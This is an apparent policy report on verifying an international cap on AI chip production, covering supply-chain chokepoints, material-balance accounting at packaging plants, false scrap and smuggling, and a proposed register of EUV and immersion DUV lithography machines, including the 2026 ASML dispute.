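Lithography machines are large, expensive and easy to count, but inspectors can't work out from them how many AI chips a factory makes. Controlling the machines is useful because it limits who can build a factory at all. Scher and Thiergart think that tracking critical equipment such as EUV machines could probably prevent covert chip production for years. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that nobody can make frontier AI chips in a secret factory today, because the plant would be too large and complex. They warn that this protection weakens if an agreement has to catch ever smaller amounts of computing power, since a simpler factory might then be enough. SMIC already makes AI chips without EUV machines, so if an agreement controlled only EUV, chipmakers could partly substitute immersion DUV.

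Chip designers have the best records of chip sales, but each controls only its own products. If governments restricted Nvidia alone, buyers could turn to Google, Amazon or AMD, and a large AI company could commission its own chip from the foundry Nvidia uses. A thief could also copy a chip design, since it is a file.

Server makers handle finished AI chips, often with serial numbers, and can stop a delivery the same day. Foxconn, Quanta and Wistron do much of the assembly, but they are far easier to replace than a foundry. Anyone who obtains packaged chips can find another company to put them into servers. Server makers' records are useful for tracking chips to data centres, but a cap at this stage would be easy to avoid.

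### How soon a cut takes effect

Epoch estimates that chips are packaged about eight weeks before they ship, and that the packager must have the HBM before then. If foundries started no more AI wafers from today, chips would continue to ship for about 16 weeks, which at a steady rate is 31 percent of a year's output. If packagers stopped, chips would continue to ship for about eight weeks, or 15 percent of a year's output. These estimates exclude Nvidia's and AMD's stocks of materials, unfinished chips and finished chips, which would extend deliveries unless the agreement froze them.

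A sudden stop at packaging would also leave about eight weeks' worth of dies unpackaged. At 2025 rates, this would be around 60,000 wafers of AI dies, which a state could store and package later if it left the agreement. To avoid this stockpile, governments would have to reduce wafer starts about two months before they reduced packaging.

A cut also works faster where capacity is already short. If packaging limits production, ten percent less packaging means about ten percent fewer chips. A ten percent cut in logic wafers may not reduce chip output at first if there are spare dies. The tightest stage changes over time, so governments could misjudge the effect of a cut if they relied on last year's bottleneck. Packaging was the main bottleneck in late 2024 and early 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer*, whereas SemiAnalysis describes TSMC's 3-nanometre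 wafers as one of the biggest constraints in 2026.

Stopping the sale of lithography machines has the slowest effect, because factories can keep producing chips with the machines they have. At first it only prevents expansion, but the effect grows each year as demand rises and old machines need replacement.

The table applies all six tests to each stage. "Good" means that the stage suits an agreement on that test.

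| Stage | Number of suppliers | Telling AI chips apart | Counting units | Speed of a cut | Harm to other industries | Bypass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lithography machines | Good: ASML alone sells EUV, and two firms sell immersion DUV | Poor: the same machine prints phone and AI chips | Fair: machines are easy to count but give only a ceiling on chips | Poor: installed machines keep running | Poor: all advanced chipmakers need them | Fair: DUV can replace EUV at a higher cost |
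| Leading-edge foundries | Good: TSMC has about 90 percent of advanced production | Fair: inspectors need design or mask records | Fair: wafer counts are exact, but working dies vary | Fair: about 16 weeks | Fair: small for a cap on AI designs, severe for a cap on all wafers | Fair: every AI chip needs a logic die, but China has its own foundries |
| HBM | Good: three firms dominate | Good: over 90 percent goes to four AI chip designers | Fair: stacks are countable, but their number per chip varies | Fair: at least 8 weeks, and longer with stockpiles | Good: factories can switch to ordinary memory | Fair: some AI chips don't use it |
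| Advanced packaging | Fair: TSMC leads, but ASE and Amkor compete | Good: over 90 percent of CoWoS goes to four AI chip designers | Good: each device has a known design | Fair: about 8 weeks | Good: few other products need CoWoS | Fair: some AI chips use other packaging |
| Chip designers | Fair: a few firms lead, but others can enter | Good: designers know their products | Good: sales records list each model | Fair: immediate for finished stock, about 16 weeks for new wafers | Good: limits can apply to AI models alone | Poor: buyers can commission another design |
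| Server assembly | Poor: many firms can do it | Good: AI servers are distinctive | Good: finished chips often have serial numbers | Good: deliveries can stop at once | Good: other servers can continue | Poor: buyers can go to another assembler |

### Late counts and early controls

The table mostly supports the rule that governments can count best late in the supply chain and control for longest near its beginning. A lithography machine can make many products and a wafer fewer, but a packaged accelerator is easier to count because it is one product with one performance figure. Control lasts longer near the beginning because a buyer may need many years to replace ASML but can replace a server assembler quickly.

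The rapid growth of packaging capacity suggests that control there would not last as long. According to the estimates Epoch uses, TSMC could process about 13,000 to 16,000 CoWoS wafers a month at the end of 2023 and 65,000 to 75,000 two years later. This is only weak evidence about outsiders, because TSMC already had the expertise, customers and equipment suppliers. But it shows that a packaging shortage can disappear within two years if an established firm invests.

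Designers are an exception. They work before the foundry but have some of the best counts, because they buy the manufacturing and sell the result, so their records cover the whole product. Server assembly, at the other end of the supply chain, is a partial exception. Each assembler can count its own chips accurately, but there are so many possible assemblers that it is hard to be sure the total is complete.

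HBM doesn't fit the rule well either. It is a component rather than a finished product, but inspectors can count it, nearly all of it goes into AI chips, and few firms can make it. If governments could control only one stage and wanted both a rough count and a cap, HBM would be a strong choice. Lithography controls could take effect faster than the rule predicts if suppliers stopped providing maintenance and spare parts for machines already in use. That would also harm phone chip production in the same factory, so it suits an emergency better than an annual quota.

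### Combining stages

The best combination uses packaging for the main count, foundry and HBM records to check it, and controls on lithography machines to prevent new factories from operating outside this monitoring. Scher and colleagues suggest a similar starting point, but also include testing and server assembly. The cap could apply to packaged chips, measured in H100-equivalents, with matching limits on AI wafer starts so that unused dies do not accumulate.

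Harack and colleagues note that control at one stage can simplify work at later stages, and that later checks can expose failures in earlier ones. Suppose a packaging plant secretly assembled 10,000 H100s. Its own records might look normal, but other factories would have shipped 10,000 dies and the HBM to go with them without a declared use. If a foundry hid the wafers instead, whoever hid them would still need undeclared HBM and packaging. If a memory maker hid HBM, the foundry and packaging counts would still be available.

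Cross-checking records only works if the records are independent. For example, if three separate checks each had a 20 percent chance of missing a diversion, all three would miss it 0.8 percent of the time. If one company could falsify two of them together, the chance would rise to 4 percent. TSMC both fabricates and packages most AI chips, so two of the three records come from one firm. Samsung makes logic dies and HBM and offers advanced packaging, so it could in principle hide a chip at every stage. For TSMC's chips, records from SK hynix or Micron provide an outside check. For a chip made entirely by Samsung, inspectors would need their own measurements or records from the designer.

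A chip without HBM or CoWoS would escape two of the checks and leave only the foundry's records. Inspectors should therefore examine new designs before mass production and treat unusually large logic dies as possible AI chips, even if they have no HBM connections. Designers' sales records would be an easy additional check, since a legitimate product should have a buyer.

If machine controls failed, counts at existing factories would remain accurate, but a state with its own foundry, memory and packaging could make chips that those counts missed. Koopmanschap and Barten think that tracking chips and halting untracked production would be technically sufficient today because so few firms are involved. They do not assess whether governments would accept the legal and commercial burdens. Their conclusion also depends on having authority over every relevant factory, and a group of allied suppliers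 would not have authority over SMIC's.

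## Counting AI chips through packaging and memory

A packaging plant takes in logic dies and HBM stacks, joins them into devices, discards those that fail and ships the rest. Each model of AI chip uses a fixed number of dies and stacks, so inspectors can compare what enters the plant with what leaves it.

### How CoWoS joins dies and memory

CoWoS stands for "chip on wafer on substrate", which is roughly the order of assembly. TSMC first makes interposers, thin layers with much finer wiring than a circuit board. It makes many of them side by side on one wafer, so the industry measures CoWoS capacity in wafers. TSMC then bonds tested logic dies and HBM stacks to each interposer through thousands of tiny metal bumps, seals the gaps with resin and cuts the wafer into modules. Finally, it mounts each module on a substrate, which connects it to a circuit board.

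The finished device is a natural unit to count. It has a model number, a serial number and a known speed, and its parts are very hard to separate and reuse. A wafer count would have to be adjusted for yield, and a server count would have to be converted into devices, since a server may hold eight and a rack 72.

Inspectors would still have to convert devices into H100-equivalents. An H100 has one logic die and five working HBM stacks. A B300 has two dies and eight stacks, and is more than twice as fast as the H100 in 16-bit arithmetic. TSMC aims to offer CoWoS with 24 HBM stacks in 2029, according to TrendForce's *TSMC Sees AI Wafer Demand Rising 11x From 2022–2026*. A cap on the number of devices would count a device with 24 stacks the same as an H100, so inspectors have to record each model separately.

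### Packaging and memory output in 2026

TSMC's CoWoS capacity could reach 120,000 to 140,000 wafers a month in 2026, according to investors' estimates in TrendForce's *TSMC CoWoS Supply-Demand Gap Reportedly Seen Narrowing from 20% to 10%* (2026). Outside packagers would add 50,000 to 60,000, bringing the industry total close to 200,000. Koopmanschap and Barten see no current alternative to TSMC's CoWoS at comparable scale or yield. But on the 2026 estimates, other firms would have a quarter to a third of capacity, so inspectors could not get a reliable count from TSMC's plants alone.

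They could not rely on estimates of capacity either. In mid-2025 DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese technology newspaper, projected that TSMC would reach 88,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026. The newer estimate is 36 to 59 percent higher, and its range spans 20,000 wafers a month. Assuming, for illustration, that a wafer carries 15 large devices, that range equals 300,000 devices a month.

The packaging shortage currently helps inspectors because a plant with more orders than it can fill has little spare capacity for secret work. TrendForce expects the shortage to ease by 2027, when TSMC plans to have expanded CoWoS capacity by more than 60 percent. Plants may then have idle machines, and inspectors would need to check that those machines really are idle.

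Other packaging methods can do much the same job as CoWoS. Intel's EMIB uses small silicon bridges embedded in the substrate instead of a full interposer. Samsung has I-Cube, and ASE has FOCoS. TSMC is also developing CoPoS, which replaces the round wafer with a rectangular panel. It plans pilot production for mid-2027, and TrendForce expects full-scale production in 2028 or 2029, with Nvidia as the first customer and some of the work in Arizona. A treaty that covered only CoWoS would soon be out of date, so it would be safer to cover any process that joins a large logic die to HBM in one package.

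The memory market shares given earlier for SK hynix, Samsung and Micron measure revenue. They are a poor guide to how many stacks each firm makes, because prices vary with the generation of memory and the contract. Stacks also differ in capacity, with 16 gigabytes each in an H100 and 36 in a B300. An agreement would need the three firms' shipment records, broken down by part number.

### The material balance

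A material balance is an account of everything that enters and leaves a plant. For each item,

closing stock = opening stock + additions − scrap − items used or shipped.

Inspectors calculate how many dies and memory stacks a plant should have in stock, then count them. The IAEA accounts for nuclear material in the same way, but weighing and chemical analysis always leave some measurement error. Dies and stacks come in whole numbers, so an honest operator's account should balance exactly once staff have corrected clerical mistakes.

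Suppose a plant packages H100s for a month, using dies from 1,000 wafers. The standard estimate of how many dies fit on a wafer is

D = πd² ÷ 4S − πd ÷ √(2S),

where d is the wafer's diameter and S the area of a die. The first term divides the area of the wafer by the area of a die, and the second subtracts the incomplete dies around the edge. For a 300 mm wafer and the H100's 814 mm² die, this gives 86.8 − 23.4, or about 63. The 1,000 wafers therefore contain 63,000 candidate dies. If 70 percent of them work, the foundry delivers 44,100.

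The yield and every other quantity in the table are assumptions, chosen to show the method.

| | Logic dies | HBM stacks | Devices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening stock | 2,000 | 10,000 | 500 |
| Received or assembled | 44,100 | 221,000 | 45,000 |
| Scrapped | 100 | 500 | 1,800 |
| Used or shipped | 45,000 | 225,000 | 42,000 |
| Closing stock | 1,000 | 5,500 | 1,700 |

Each column balances, and the columns are consistent with one another. An H100 uses one die and five memory stacks, so 45,000 devices should use 45,000 dies and 225,000 stacks.

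If the manager secretly sells 1,000 of these devices and reports that the plant assembled only 44,000, the books will show 1,000 dies and 5,000 stacks that didn't go into any reported device. The manager can't claim that these parts are still in the storeroom if inspectors count the stock there.

The manager could instead claim that 1,000 fewer dies arrived. If the plant's owner also owns the foundry, as TSMC does, it could support this claim by reporting a yield of 68.4 percent instead of 70, which would look like normal variation. But the manager would still have to account for 5,000 HBM stacks, which came from another company.

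### Checking the packager against its memory suppliers

Inspectors can ask the memory maker how many stacks it sent to the plant. In the example, its records would show 221,000. If the packager admitted receiving only 216,000, the gap of 5,000 stacks would reveal a diversion of 1,000 H100s. When a chip designer buys the memory and has it sent to the packager, the designer's purchase records provide another check.

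Monthly totals are too coarse for this comparison. The plant in the example receives about 7,400 stacks a day, so one late delivery at the end of the month could create a larger gap than the diversion did. Inspectors would have to match each delivery by lot or serial number. They would also have to match part numbers, because a plant could otherwise hide missing stacks by claiming to have built a chip model that uses more memory.

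The packager might admit that all 221,000 stacks arrived but report that it damaged 5,500 of them when it had damaged only 500. Inspectors could not detect this from the memory maker's records, so they would have to see the damaged stacks.

### How small an error matters

Even if an agreement accounted for 99 percent of new chips, it would miss 100,000 out of every 10 million H100-equivalents produced. At the growth rate given earlier, the world added about 14 million in the year to May 2026, so 10 million is less than a year's supply. If each missing chip does 10¹⁵ useful operations per second, together they do 10²⁰. They would reach 10²⁴ FLOP, the MIRI draft's limit on training, in 10,000 seconds, or under three hours.

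For this reason, Scher and colleagues assess the danger by the absolute number of untracked chips. The table shows their estimates and each number's share of 10 million. The last column shows how long after the start of the agreement they expect authorities to have registered existing clusters of that size.

| Untracked H100s | Share of 10 million | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Clusters of this size registered by |
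|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 1% | Under 3 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 28 hours | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 0.01% | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 0.001% | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 0.00016% | 2 years | Year 2 |

The times are based on chips running at half their peak 8-bit speed, which Scher and colleagues call realistic but optimistic. At 40 percent of peak 16-bit speed, 100,000 H100s would take about seven hours. Spreading the chips across several sites would slow them further. A count with a 1 percent error would still be too imprecise, because even at ten times the original estimate, a violator would need little more than a day.

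The IAEA also uses an absolute standard for plutonium. It treats 8 kilograms as a significant quantity whether a country owns 10 kilograms or 10 tonnes. As an industry grows, meeting the same standard requires a more accurate count. To notice 1,000 chips missing from 10 million, inspectors must account for 99.99 percent of the total. If production doubles, they must account for 99.995 percent.

Some proposals would leave many more chips untracked. Under Plan A, a proposal from the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development, the United States and China would track 98.5 percent of chips (*AI Futures Project Releases Plan A*, 2026). With a stock of 20 million H100-equivalents, that would leave 300,000 untracked, enough to reach 10²⁴ FLOP in under an hour. Plan A can allow more untracked chips than the MIRI draft because it would let AI development continue into the 2030s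 and pause it at a much higher level. Tracking 98.5 percent of chips would be far too little for a treaty that banned training at 10²⁴ FLOP.

Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that chips are easier to acquire outside an agreement when fewer are needed, but argue that chip tracking does not fundamentally break down at any particular cluster size. That is probably true of a factory count if nobody lies, since a barcode system can track 10 million parcels, but it is less convincing if someone inside the plant can declare working chips to be waste.

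### False scrap

False scrap is hard to detect because every packaging plant also produces real scrap. At the 4 percent failure rate in the example, plants that shipped 10 million H100s would scrap about 417,000 more. If a quarter of those worked, that quarter would be enough for the three-hour training run.

Classifying a chip as defective is also partly a commercial judgement. Designers often switch off the faulty parts of a die and sell the rest. The H100 uses only 132 of the 144 processor blocks on its die. A chip that fails Nvidia's specification might still be useful to a government that has no other source.

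Packaging plants should follow the MIRI draft's rule for chips in use, under which a broken chip counts as working until inspectors certify its destruction. The draft also bans salvaging or reselling components without permission. In the example, inspectors would count 1,800 failed devices, 100 loose dies and 500 loose stacks each month and watch the plant crush them. If they could not attend every time, the plant could keep the scrap under seal, and inspectors could test a sample before the scrap was destroyed. If a tenth of the failed devices worked, inspectors who tested 29 at random would have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one working device.

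In the example, the foundry rejects 18,900 dies, more than ten times the number of devices that fail at the packager. Inspectors might not be able to check them all, but a smuggler who took working dies from the scrap would still need five HBM stacks for each. Strict control of scrapped memory can therefore partly compensate for weaker control of scrapped dies.

### Unmonitored plants and unusual designs

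A secret packaging line could be small. At 15 devices per wafer, 1,000 devices would take fewer than 70 CoWoS wafers, while the industry can process nearly 200,000 a month. Dies and HBM missing from the monitored factories' accounts could still reveal the line, unless the state can make both parts itself. Whether China can do so depends largely on its progress in HBM.

Cerebras and Groq, both American companies, have built AI chips without HBM. The memory check would miss these chips, so inspectors would have to count them at the foundry and at final test.

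The count would exclude phones and home computers. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, a blog post defending Plan A, cites the plan's estimate that training one frontier model would take 5 to 10 percent of all the phones and computers in the world. The largest decentralised training run so far reached about 0.1 percent of frontier scale, and even that run used AI chips.

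The estimate applies to a frontier model, whereas the MIRI draft bans much smaller runs. If a frontier model takes 10²⁶ FLOP, a run of 10²⁴ would need one hundredth as many devices, or 0.05 to 0.1 percent of the world's total. That is still millions of phones and computers, which would be hard to collect in secret, so leaving consumer devices out seems safe for now. According to Astral Codex Ten, Plan A calls for reconsidering this if production of consumer hardware is heading for about twice its current level. Governments might then tax these devices to limit output, or require makers to redesign the chips so they could not train AI.

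### From the packaging plant to the data centre

An accurate count at the packaging plant does not show where the chips go next. With a chain of custody, the server maker, distributor and data centre each keep the same kind of account as the packager. A transfer is complete only when the sender and receiver have recorded the same serial numbers.

Totals are not enough here either, because so many chips are in transit at any time. If the world adds 14 million H100-equivalents a year and each takes two weeks to reach its data centre, more than 500,000 are in transit. Inspectors would have to follow individual shipments and investigate any that do not arrive on schedule.

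The MIRI draft requires the sending and receiving states in an international transfer to agree with the inspectorate on the route, who has custody and how the recipient confirms delivery. Each state must also give the inspectorate a register of the location, type and number of chips in its large clusters, and update it at least every 90 days. That interval is too long to catch a theft in time. Someone who stole 1,000 H100s the day after an update could reach 10²⁴ FLOP almost 80 days before the next update was due. Data centres would need to report missing chips at once, and cameras or frequent spot checks would have to catch any data centre that failed to report.

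Serial numbers on labels are also easy to misuse. A dishonest data centre operator could move the label from a working chip to a broken one, show the broken one to inspectors and sell the working one. Inspectors could prevent this by switching on a sample of chips and measuring their performance. Scher and Thiergart note that some chips, including the H100, contain a private cryptographic key that could identify them electronically, but they are unsure how hard the key is to extract.

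Prevention matters because lost chips are hard to recover. Scher and Thiergart point out that AI chips look much like other computers from a distance and have no notable physical signature. Plutonium, by contrast, emits detectable radiation.

### Chips made before monitoring began

A material balance needs an opening stock, but nobody has an exact figure for the world's AI chips. Scher and colleagues would reconstruct it from several years of sales records held by chip designers such as Nvidia and Huawei and by server makers such as Dell and Supermicro. Authorities would then compare sales with what owners declare. Some chips would be missing because they broke or because their owners discarded or resold them, and authorities could not tell these from hidden chips using the sales records.

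Smuggling has already made the gap large. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China, or 0.5 to 5 percent of a world stock of 20 million H100-equivalents. Even the low figure would be enough for the three-hour run. The range is also so wide that inspectors who found 500,000 smuggled chips would not know whether they had found nearly all of them or only half.

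Governments could offer owners money or cheap electricity to move their chips into monitored sites, and could buy broken chips so that nobody repairs them. Police could pose as buyers or sellers on the black market. These methods work best against companies and individuals. A government that wanted to hide chips would not report itself, so other states would depend on sales records, whistleblowers, inspections and intelligence.

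The largest sites should be quick to find. Scher and colleagues assume that cluster sizes follow a Pareto distribution, in which a few sites hold most of the chips, so authorities could register most chips long before most clusters. But Article V of their treaty text gives states 120 days to find and consolidate every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents, while their timetable allows two years for clusters between 16 and 100. A government could easily miss the legal deadline despite an honest effort, which would give dishonest governments an excuse for missing it too.

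Owners of hidden chips could spread them over many small sites, each below the registration limit, and train one model over the internet. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) describes this as a loophole in the original draft, which banned such networks but gave inspectors little chance of recognising one. If inspectors found one site, its owner could deny that it was part of a larger network.

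MIRI's remedy was to limit memory as well as computing power. A site now counts as a large cluster if its chips have more than 1,280 gigabytes of memory in total, the amount in 16 H100s. The memory limit allows four B300s, which have 288 gigabytes each, while the computing limit alone would allow about six. In MIRI's simulation, the change nearly doubles the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model and requires five times as many sites. The operation would need tens of thousands of sites, with technicians visiting each one, so a whistleblower could easily expose it.

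The simulation extrapolates from published experiments to untested scales, so these figures are uncertain. They also describe a frontier-scale run, and a run just above 10²⁴ FLOP would need far fewer sites. The memory limit makes hidden chips harder to use, but inspectors cannot use it to work out how many there are.

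## Registering and monitoring lithography machines

Inspectors can count chips only at factories they know about, so a state with its own secret supply chain would escape the packaging and memory counts. But its foundry and memory plant would still need lithography machines. With a register of these machines, governments would know where such factories could exist. The MIRI draft includes monitoring of EUV machines but gives no method for it.

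### What a register would hold

The manufacturer would enter each lithography machine in a register before it left the assembly hall, and the owner would report every sale, move and upgrade. Inspectors would close the entry only after they had watched the machine's destruction. No international agreement requires such a register today. The register would need at least seven kinds of information.

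| Entry | Why inspectors need it | How they could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Serial number | Shows whether a machine is missing | Compare the machine with the manufacturer's production records |
| Site | Shows which factories can print advanced chips | Installation reports, network connection, visits |
| Owner | Exposes purchases through intermediaries | Sales contracts and payments |
| Configuration | Upgrades make a machine faster or more precise | Upgrade invoices, installed software |
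| Service history | Shows roughly how much the machine runs | Engineers' reports, spare-parts orders |
| Relocation | Reveals a move to a more advanced production line | Transport crews, customs records |
| Retirement | A retired machine is a source of parts | Witnessed dismantling |

Lithography machines can change owners through the second-hand market. ASML (2026) reported selling 153 new and 17 used lithography machines of all kinds in the first half of the year. Customers also upgrade their machines, so a register entry could understate a machine's speed within months. ASML's service and upgrade business earned €3.29 billion in the third quarter, about €400 million more than the company had forecast, largely because customers wanted upgrades that raise output, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026).

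ASML already has much of the evidence needed to check the register. Its engineers install each EUV machine, so they know where it is. Orders for spare parts provide another check, because a factory that declares five machines but uses enough parts for six may have an undeclared machine. The machines also send diagnostic data to ASML over a network, which could reveal changes to the registered machines between visits.

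Inspectors would still have to see the machines. Random audits can detect thousands of missing chips, but they work badly for lithography machines, where even one missing machine matters. If one of 314 machines were missing, auditors who checked 30 registry entries at random would have less than a 10 percent chance of picking it. They would need to check 299 entries for a 95 percent chance, so they might as well visit every machine. Visiting every EUV machine is feasible because a few large chipmakers own nearly all of them and keep many at the same sites.

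### What ASML can see

ASML delivered 48 EUV machines in 2025 and has about 80 deliveries in view for 2027, according to the blog post *ASML Plans 60 Plus EUV Systems in 2026 as Memory Expansion Accelerates* (2026). It expects to ship about 65 standard EUV machines in 2026, according to *艾司摩爾 (ASML) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026), StatementDog's summary of the company's July call with investors. ASML also sells a newer type, High-NA EUV, which prints finer patterns. Four customers were running ten of these machines in total when Bits&Chips published *ASML expects high-NA EUV to reach production-grade availability by year end*.

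The best count of EUV machines comes from a document that ASML circulated in Washington in the spring of 2026. TechSpot's *The Trump administration suspects an ASML chipmaking machine made it into China* (2026) reports that the document listed 314 machines in use and 26 retired, with none in China. At 65 deliveries a year, the number in use would grow by about a fifth annually.

In the same document ASML claimed that it could automatically detect "any interruption, abnormal behavior, or loss of connectivity" in any EUV machine, and that customers cannot move a machine without its help. The second claim is plausible, since an EUV machine weighs 180 tons and is about the size of a school bus, according to IO+'s *ASML denies selling advanced chip machine to China* (2026). In December ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, repeated that the company knows where every EUV machine is and how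 it is running, according to 凤凰网's *ASML CEO富凯：我们注重商业信誉！彻查全球314台EUV光刻机后无一台在中国大陆* (2026).

These claims are about detection and don't imply that ASML could switch a machine off. If governments wanted remote shutdown, they would have to protect it from hackers and agree on who could order it. A false command could stop production at TSMC, so chipmakers would probably resist. An alert when a machine loses its connection is less risky, but an owner could blame a network fault, and inspectors would need to arrive before anyone could dismantle the machine.

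### The dispute of June 2026

ASML had written the document because the US government doubted its account. Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, had asked the company's leaders whether an EUV machine could have reached China in violation of export rules. Bloomberg reported the matter in June. ASML replied that it had never shipped an EUV machine to China, nor any component specially designed for one.

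TechSpot reports that senior American officials, speaking anonymously, accused ASML of bad faith and of exporting EUV-related equipment to China, including specialised transport equipment. The officials released no documents and did not claim to have proof of a working machine in China. *Has China obtained the world's most important machine?*, an Economist article published by the Hindustan Times, reports that people briefed on the allegation called it "unverified" yet "not unfounded". Many industry experts thought it highly unlikely that a whole machine had reached China, but some thought that components might have, perhaps through ASML's suppliers. In early July the Dutch trade minister said his government was not investigating.

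A shared register could have settled whether a complete ASML machine was missing. Inspectors from several governments could have visited the 314 working machines, checked their serial numbers against the register and traced the 26 retired ones. They would not have needed access to China, because finding all 340 machines elsewhere would have shown that none was there. The United States could also have asked for a check on a particular machine without revealing its intelligence.

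This reasoning assumes that ASML built exactly 340 machines. A government that suspected ASML of bad faith would hardly accept ASML's own total, so inspectors would need records from another company. Casteels (2026), in *Why ASML's Semiconductor Monopoly Doesn't Give Europe Strategic Control*, notes that the optics come from Zeiss in Germany and the light source from an ASML division in San Diego. Zeiss's delivery records would be the better check because ASML doesn't keep them. If Zeiss had delivered more sets of optics than ASML could account for in machines and declared spares, inspectors would know to look for the rest.

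The register would not have settled the allegation about components unless it also covered components. It also would not have shown whether China had built its own EUV machine. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a team of former ASML engineers had built a prototype of one. American officials may have had evidence of Chinese EUV work and wrongly inferred that an ASML machine was involved. With a complete register, they could have ruled out an ASML machine and concentrated on parts and former employees.

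### How many chips one machine can support

Governments that lose track of a machine need to know how much it could produce. The number of wafers a lithography machine can support each month is

W = E × H ÷ L,

where E is the number of exposures per hour, H the operating hours in the month and L the number of exposures each wafer needs on that kind of machine. One exposure here means one pass of a whole wafer through the machine.

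Suppose, in round numbers, that an EUV machine makes 200 exposures an hour and each wafer needs 20. Bits&Chips reports that ASML wants its High-NA machines to be available 90 percent of the time by the end of 2026, or 657 hours in an average month. At that availability, the machine could support 200 × 657 ÷ 20 = 6,570 wafers a month. With 63 H100-sized dies on a wafer and 70 percent of them working, as in the packaging example, those wafers would yield about 290,000 working dies, enough for 290,000 H100s or 145,000 chips with two dies each.

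This is an upper bound on what one machine can support. If all 314 EUV machines printed only AI chips at this rate, they would produce about 1.1 billion H100 dies a year. The world added about 14 million H100-equivalents in the year to May 2026, so the formula overstates actual production by a factor of almost 80.

The gap has several causes. EUV machines also print phone processors and memory, and memory makers provided 46 percent of ASML's equipment revenue in the third quarter of 2026. Machines sit idle when no wafers are ready, repeat faulty exposures, and run more slowly when a layer needs more light. Etching and other steps may be slower than lithography, and the finished dies are of little use for AI without packaging and, usually, HBM. To keep the bound valid, inspectors should assume the fastest speed the machine could reach after an upgrade and the fewest exposures a working design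 could need.

The bound gives governments a worst case for a machine that disappears, but it doesn't help much against a registered factory that prints a few extra wafers. On the same assumptions, one lot of 25 wafers needs 500 exposures, so the machine could print the EUV layers for more than 1,000 H100s in two and a half hours. A record of when the machine was running would not reveal such a small lot.

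An exposure counter would be more useful. Inspectors could compare its count with the foundry's production log, because each wafer missing from the log would still add 20 exposures. But engineers legitimately repeat exposures and run test wafers. If these made up 1 percent of the total, or about 1,300 exposures a month, they could hide two unlogged lots. To detect a diversion of that size, inspectors would still have to examine individual lots or rely on the packaging and memory counts.

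### Why EUV machines are not enough

A register of only EUV machines would omit SMIC's AI chip factories, which use immersion DUV machines. SMIC was already selling 7-nanometre chips made this way in 2022 (American Enterprise Institute, *The Lithography Loophole*, 2026). Ball (2025), of the Foundation for American Innovation, testified to Congress that China's HBM and all of its advanced AI chips depend on ASML's immersion machines.

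A 7-nanometre chip goes through more than 80 lithography steps, according to the American Enterprise Institute. With immersion DUV, a factory must expose each of the dozen or so most critical layers two to four times. SMIC's 5-nanometre process may be 40 to 50 percent more expensive than TSMC's, with as few as 20 percent of dies working, but a government that wants AI chips badly enough can accept the extra expense and low yield.

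The capacity formula also works for immersion machines, but its result depends heavily on L. The American Enterprise Institute puts the speed of the machines China mostly buys at 275 to 330 wafers an hour and calculates a ceiling of 2.4 million exposures a year, which corresponds to the lower speed with no stoppages. At that speed and 90 percent availability, a machine makes about 181,000 exposures a month.

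If a lithography machine prints only the 12 critical layers, twice each, and simpler machines print the rest, it can support about 7,500 wafers a month. If it prints all 80 layers and exposes the critical ones four times, each wafer needs 116 exposures and the machine can support only about 1,560 wafers a month. Huawei's Ascend 910C, a leading Chinese AI chip, has two logic dies. If those dies are as large as the H100's and only 20 percent work, one machine could support between 118,000 and 569,000 910Cs a year.

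According to *Китай накопил 343 установки ASML для выпуска 7-нм чипов* (2026), the Center for Technology and Statecraft (CTS), a Washington think tank, estimates that one NXT:1980i, the most common immersion model in China, could support more than 100,000 chips of this class a year. This is near the bottom of the range, but may rest on different assumptions about yield and exposures. By either estimate, a single unregistered immersion machine could in a year print dies for a hundred times the 1,000 chips that would defeat the MIRI draft's training limit.

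As with EUV, actual output is far below capacity. Huawei aims to make 1.6 million logic dies in 2026, enough for 800,000 chips with two dies each. Even at the lower estimate, seven immersion machines could in theory print all of these dies. Chinese chipmakers have 343 immersion machines, according to CTS.

### The cost of a larger register

The estimate of 343 machines also shows how little outsiders can learn without a register. Tom's Hardware's *China stockpiled 343 immersion DUV tools for advanced chipmaking* says nobody can reconstruct CTS's recent figures from ASML's published accounts, and it is unclear how many of the machines still work. The total also excludes machines at foreign companies' factories in China. A register listing owners and sites could supply this information.

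Adding just these machines would more than double a register of 314 EUV machines, to 657. The full number would be much higher, because chipmakers elsewhere also use immersion DUV machines. ASML sold 131 of them worldwide in 2025, nearly three times its EUV deliveries. The register would also need to include Nikon's machines and the few that Chinese companies make, and ASML's records would not help with either. The Standard's *Inclusive governance takes center stage* reports that about 20 Chinese machines are planned for 2027.

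Owners and locations are also harder to track. CNAS (2025), an American think tank, warns that companies that cannot buy certain immersion machines under current controls may obtain them illegally from companies that can. Ball adds that some machines sold for making older kinds of chip end up in storage or on more advanced production lines. Used machines of a similar model are also for sale, according to *Китайские чипмейкеры накопили 343 иммерсионных DUV-сканера* (2026). ASML's assurance that customers can't move a machine without its help was about EUV machines, so governments should not assume that it holds for immersion DUV.

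Governments could keep the register manageable by leaving out machines that are too imprecise for advanced chips. The American Enterprise Institute proposes basing export controls on measurable features such as wavelength, immersion and overlay, which is how accurately a machine aligns one exposure with the last. The same criteria would suit a register. Overlay matters most for repeated exposures, because small misalignments ruin the pattern. The NXT:1980i can match layers to within 2.5 nanometres. Nick Brown, a co-founder of CTS quoted in ChinaTalk, judges the machine good enough for 7-nanometre logic and for HBM2E, an older generation of HBM. Inspectors would have to record software as well as hardware, since a software change can prepare a machine for repeated exposures.

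Some subsystems also belong in the register, because a smuggler could ship a machine in pieces, although the American Enterprise Institute thinks that assembling one this way would be much harder than buying it whole. An EUV machine has more than 100,000 parts, so registering them all would be impractical, but governments could register the optics, the light source and the stage that moves the wafer. With three subsystems for each of 657 machines, the register would have about 2,600 entries, counting the machines themselves. Even a register several times that size would be much smaller than one of 20 million AI chips.

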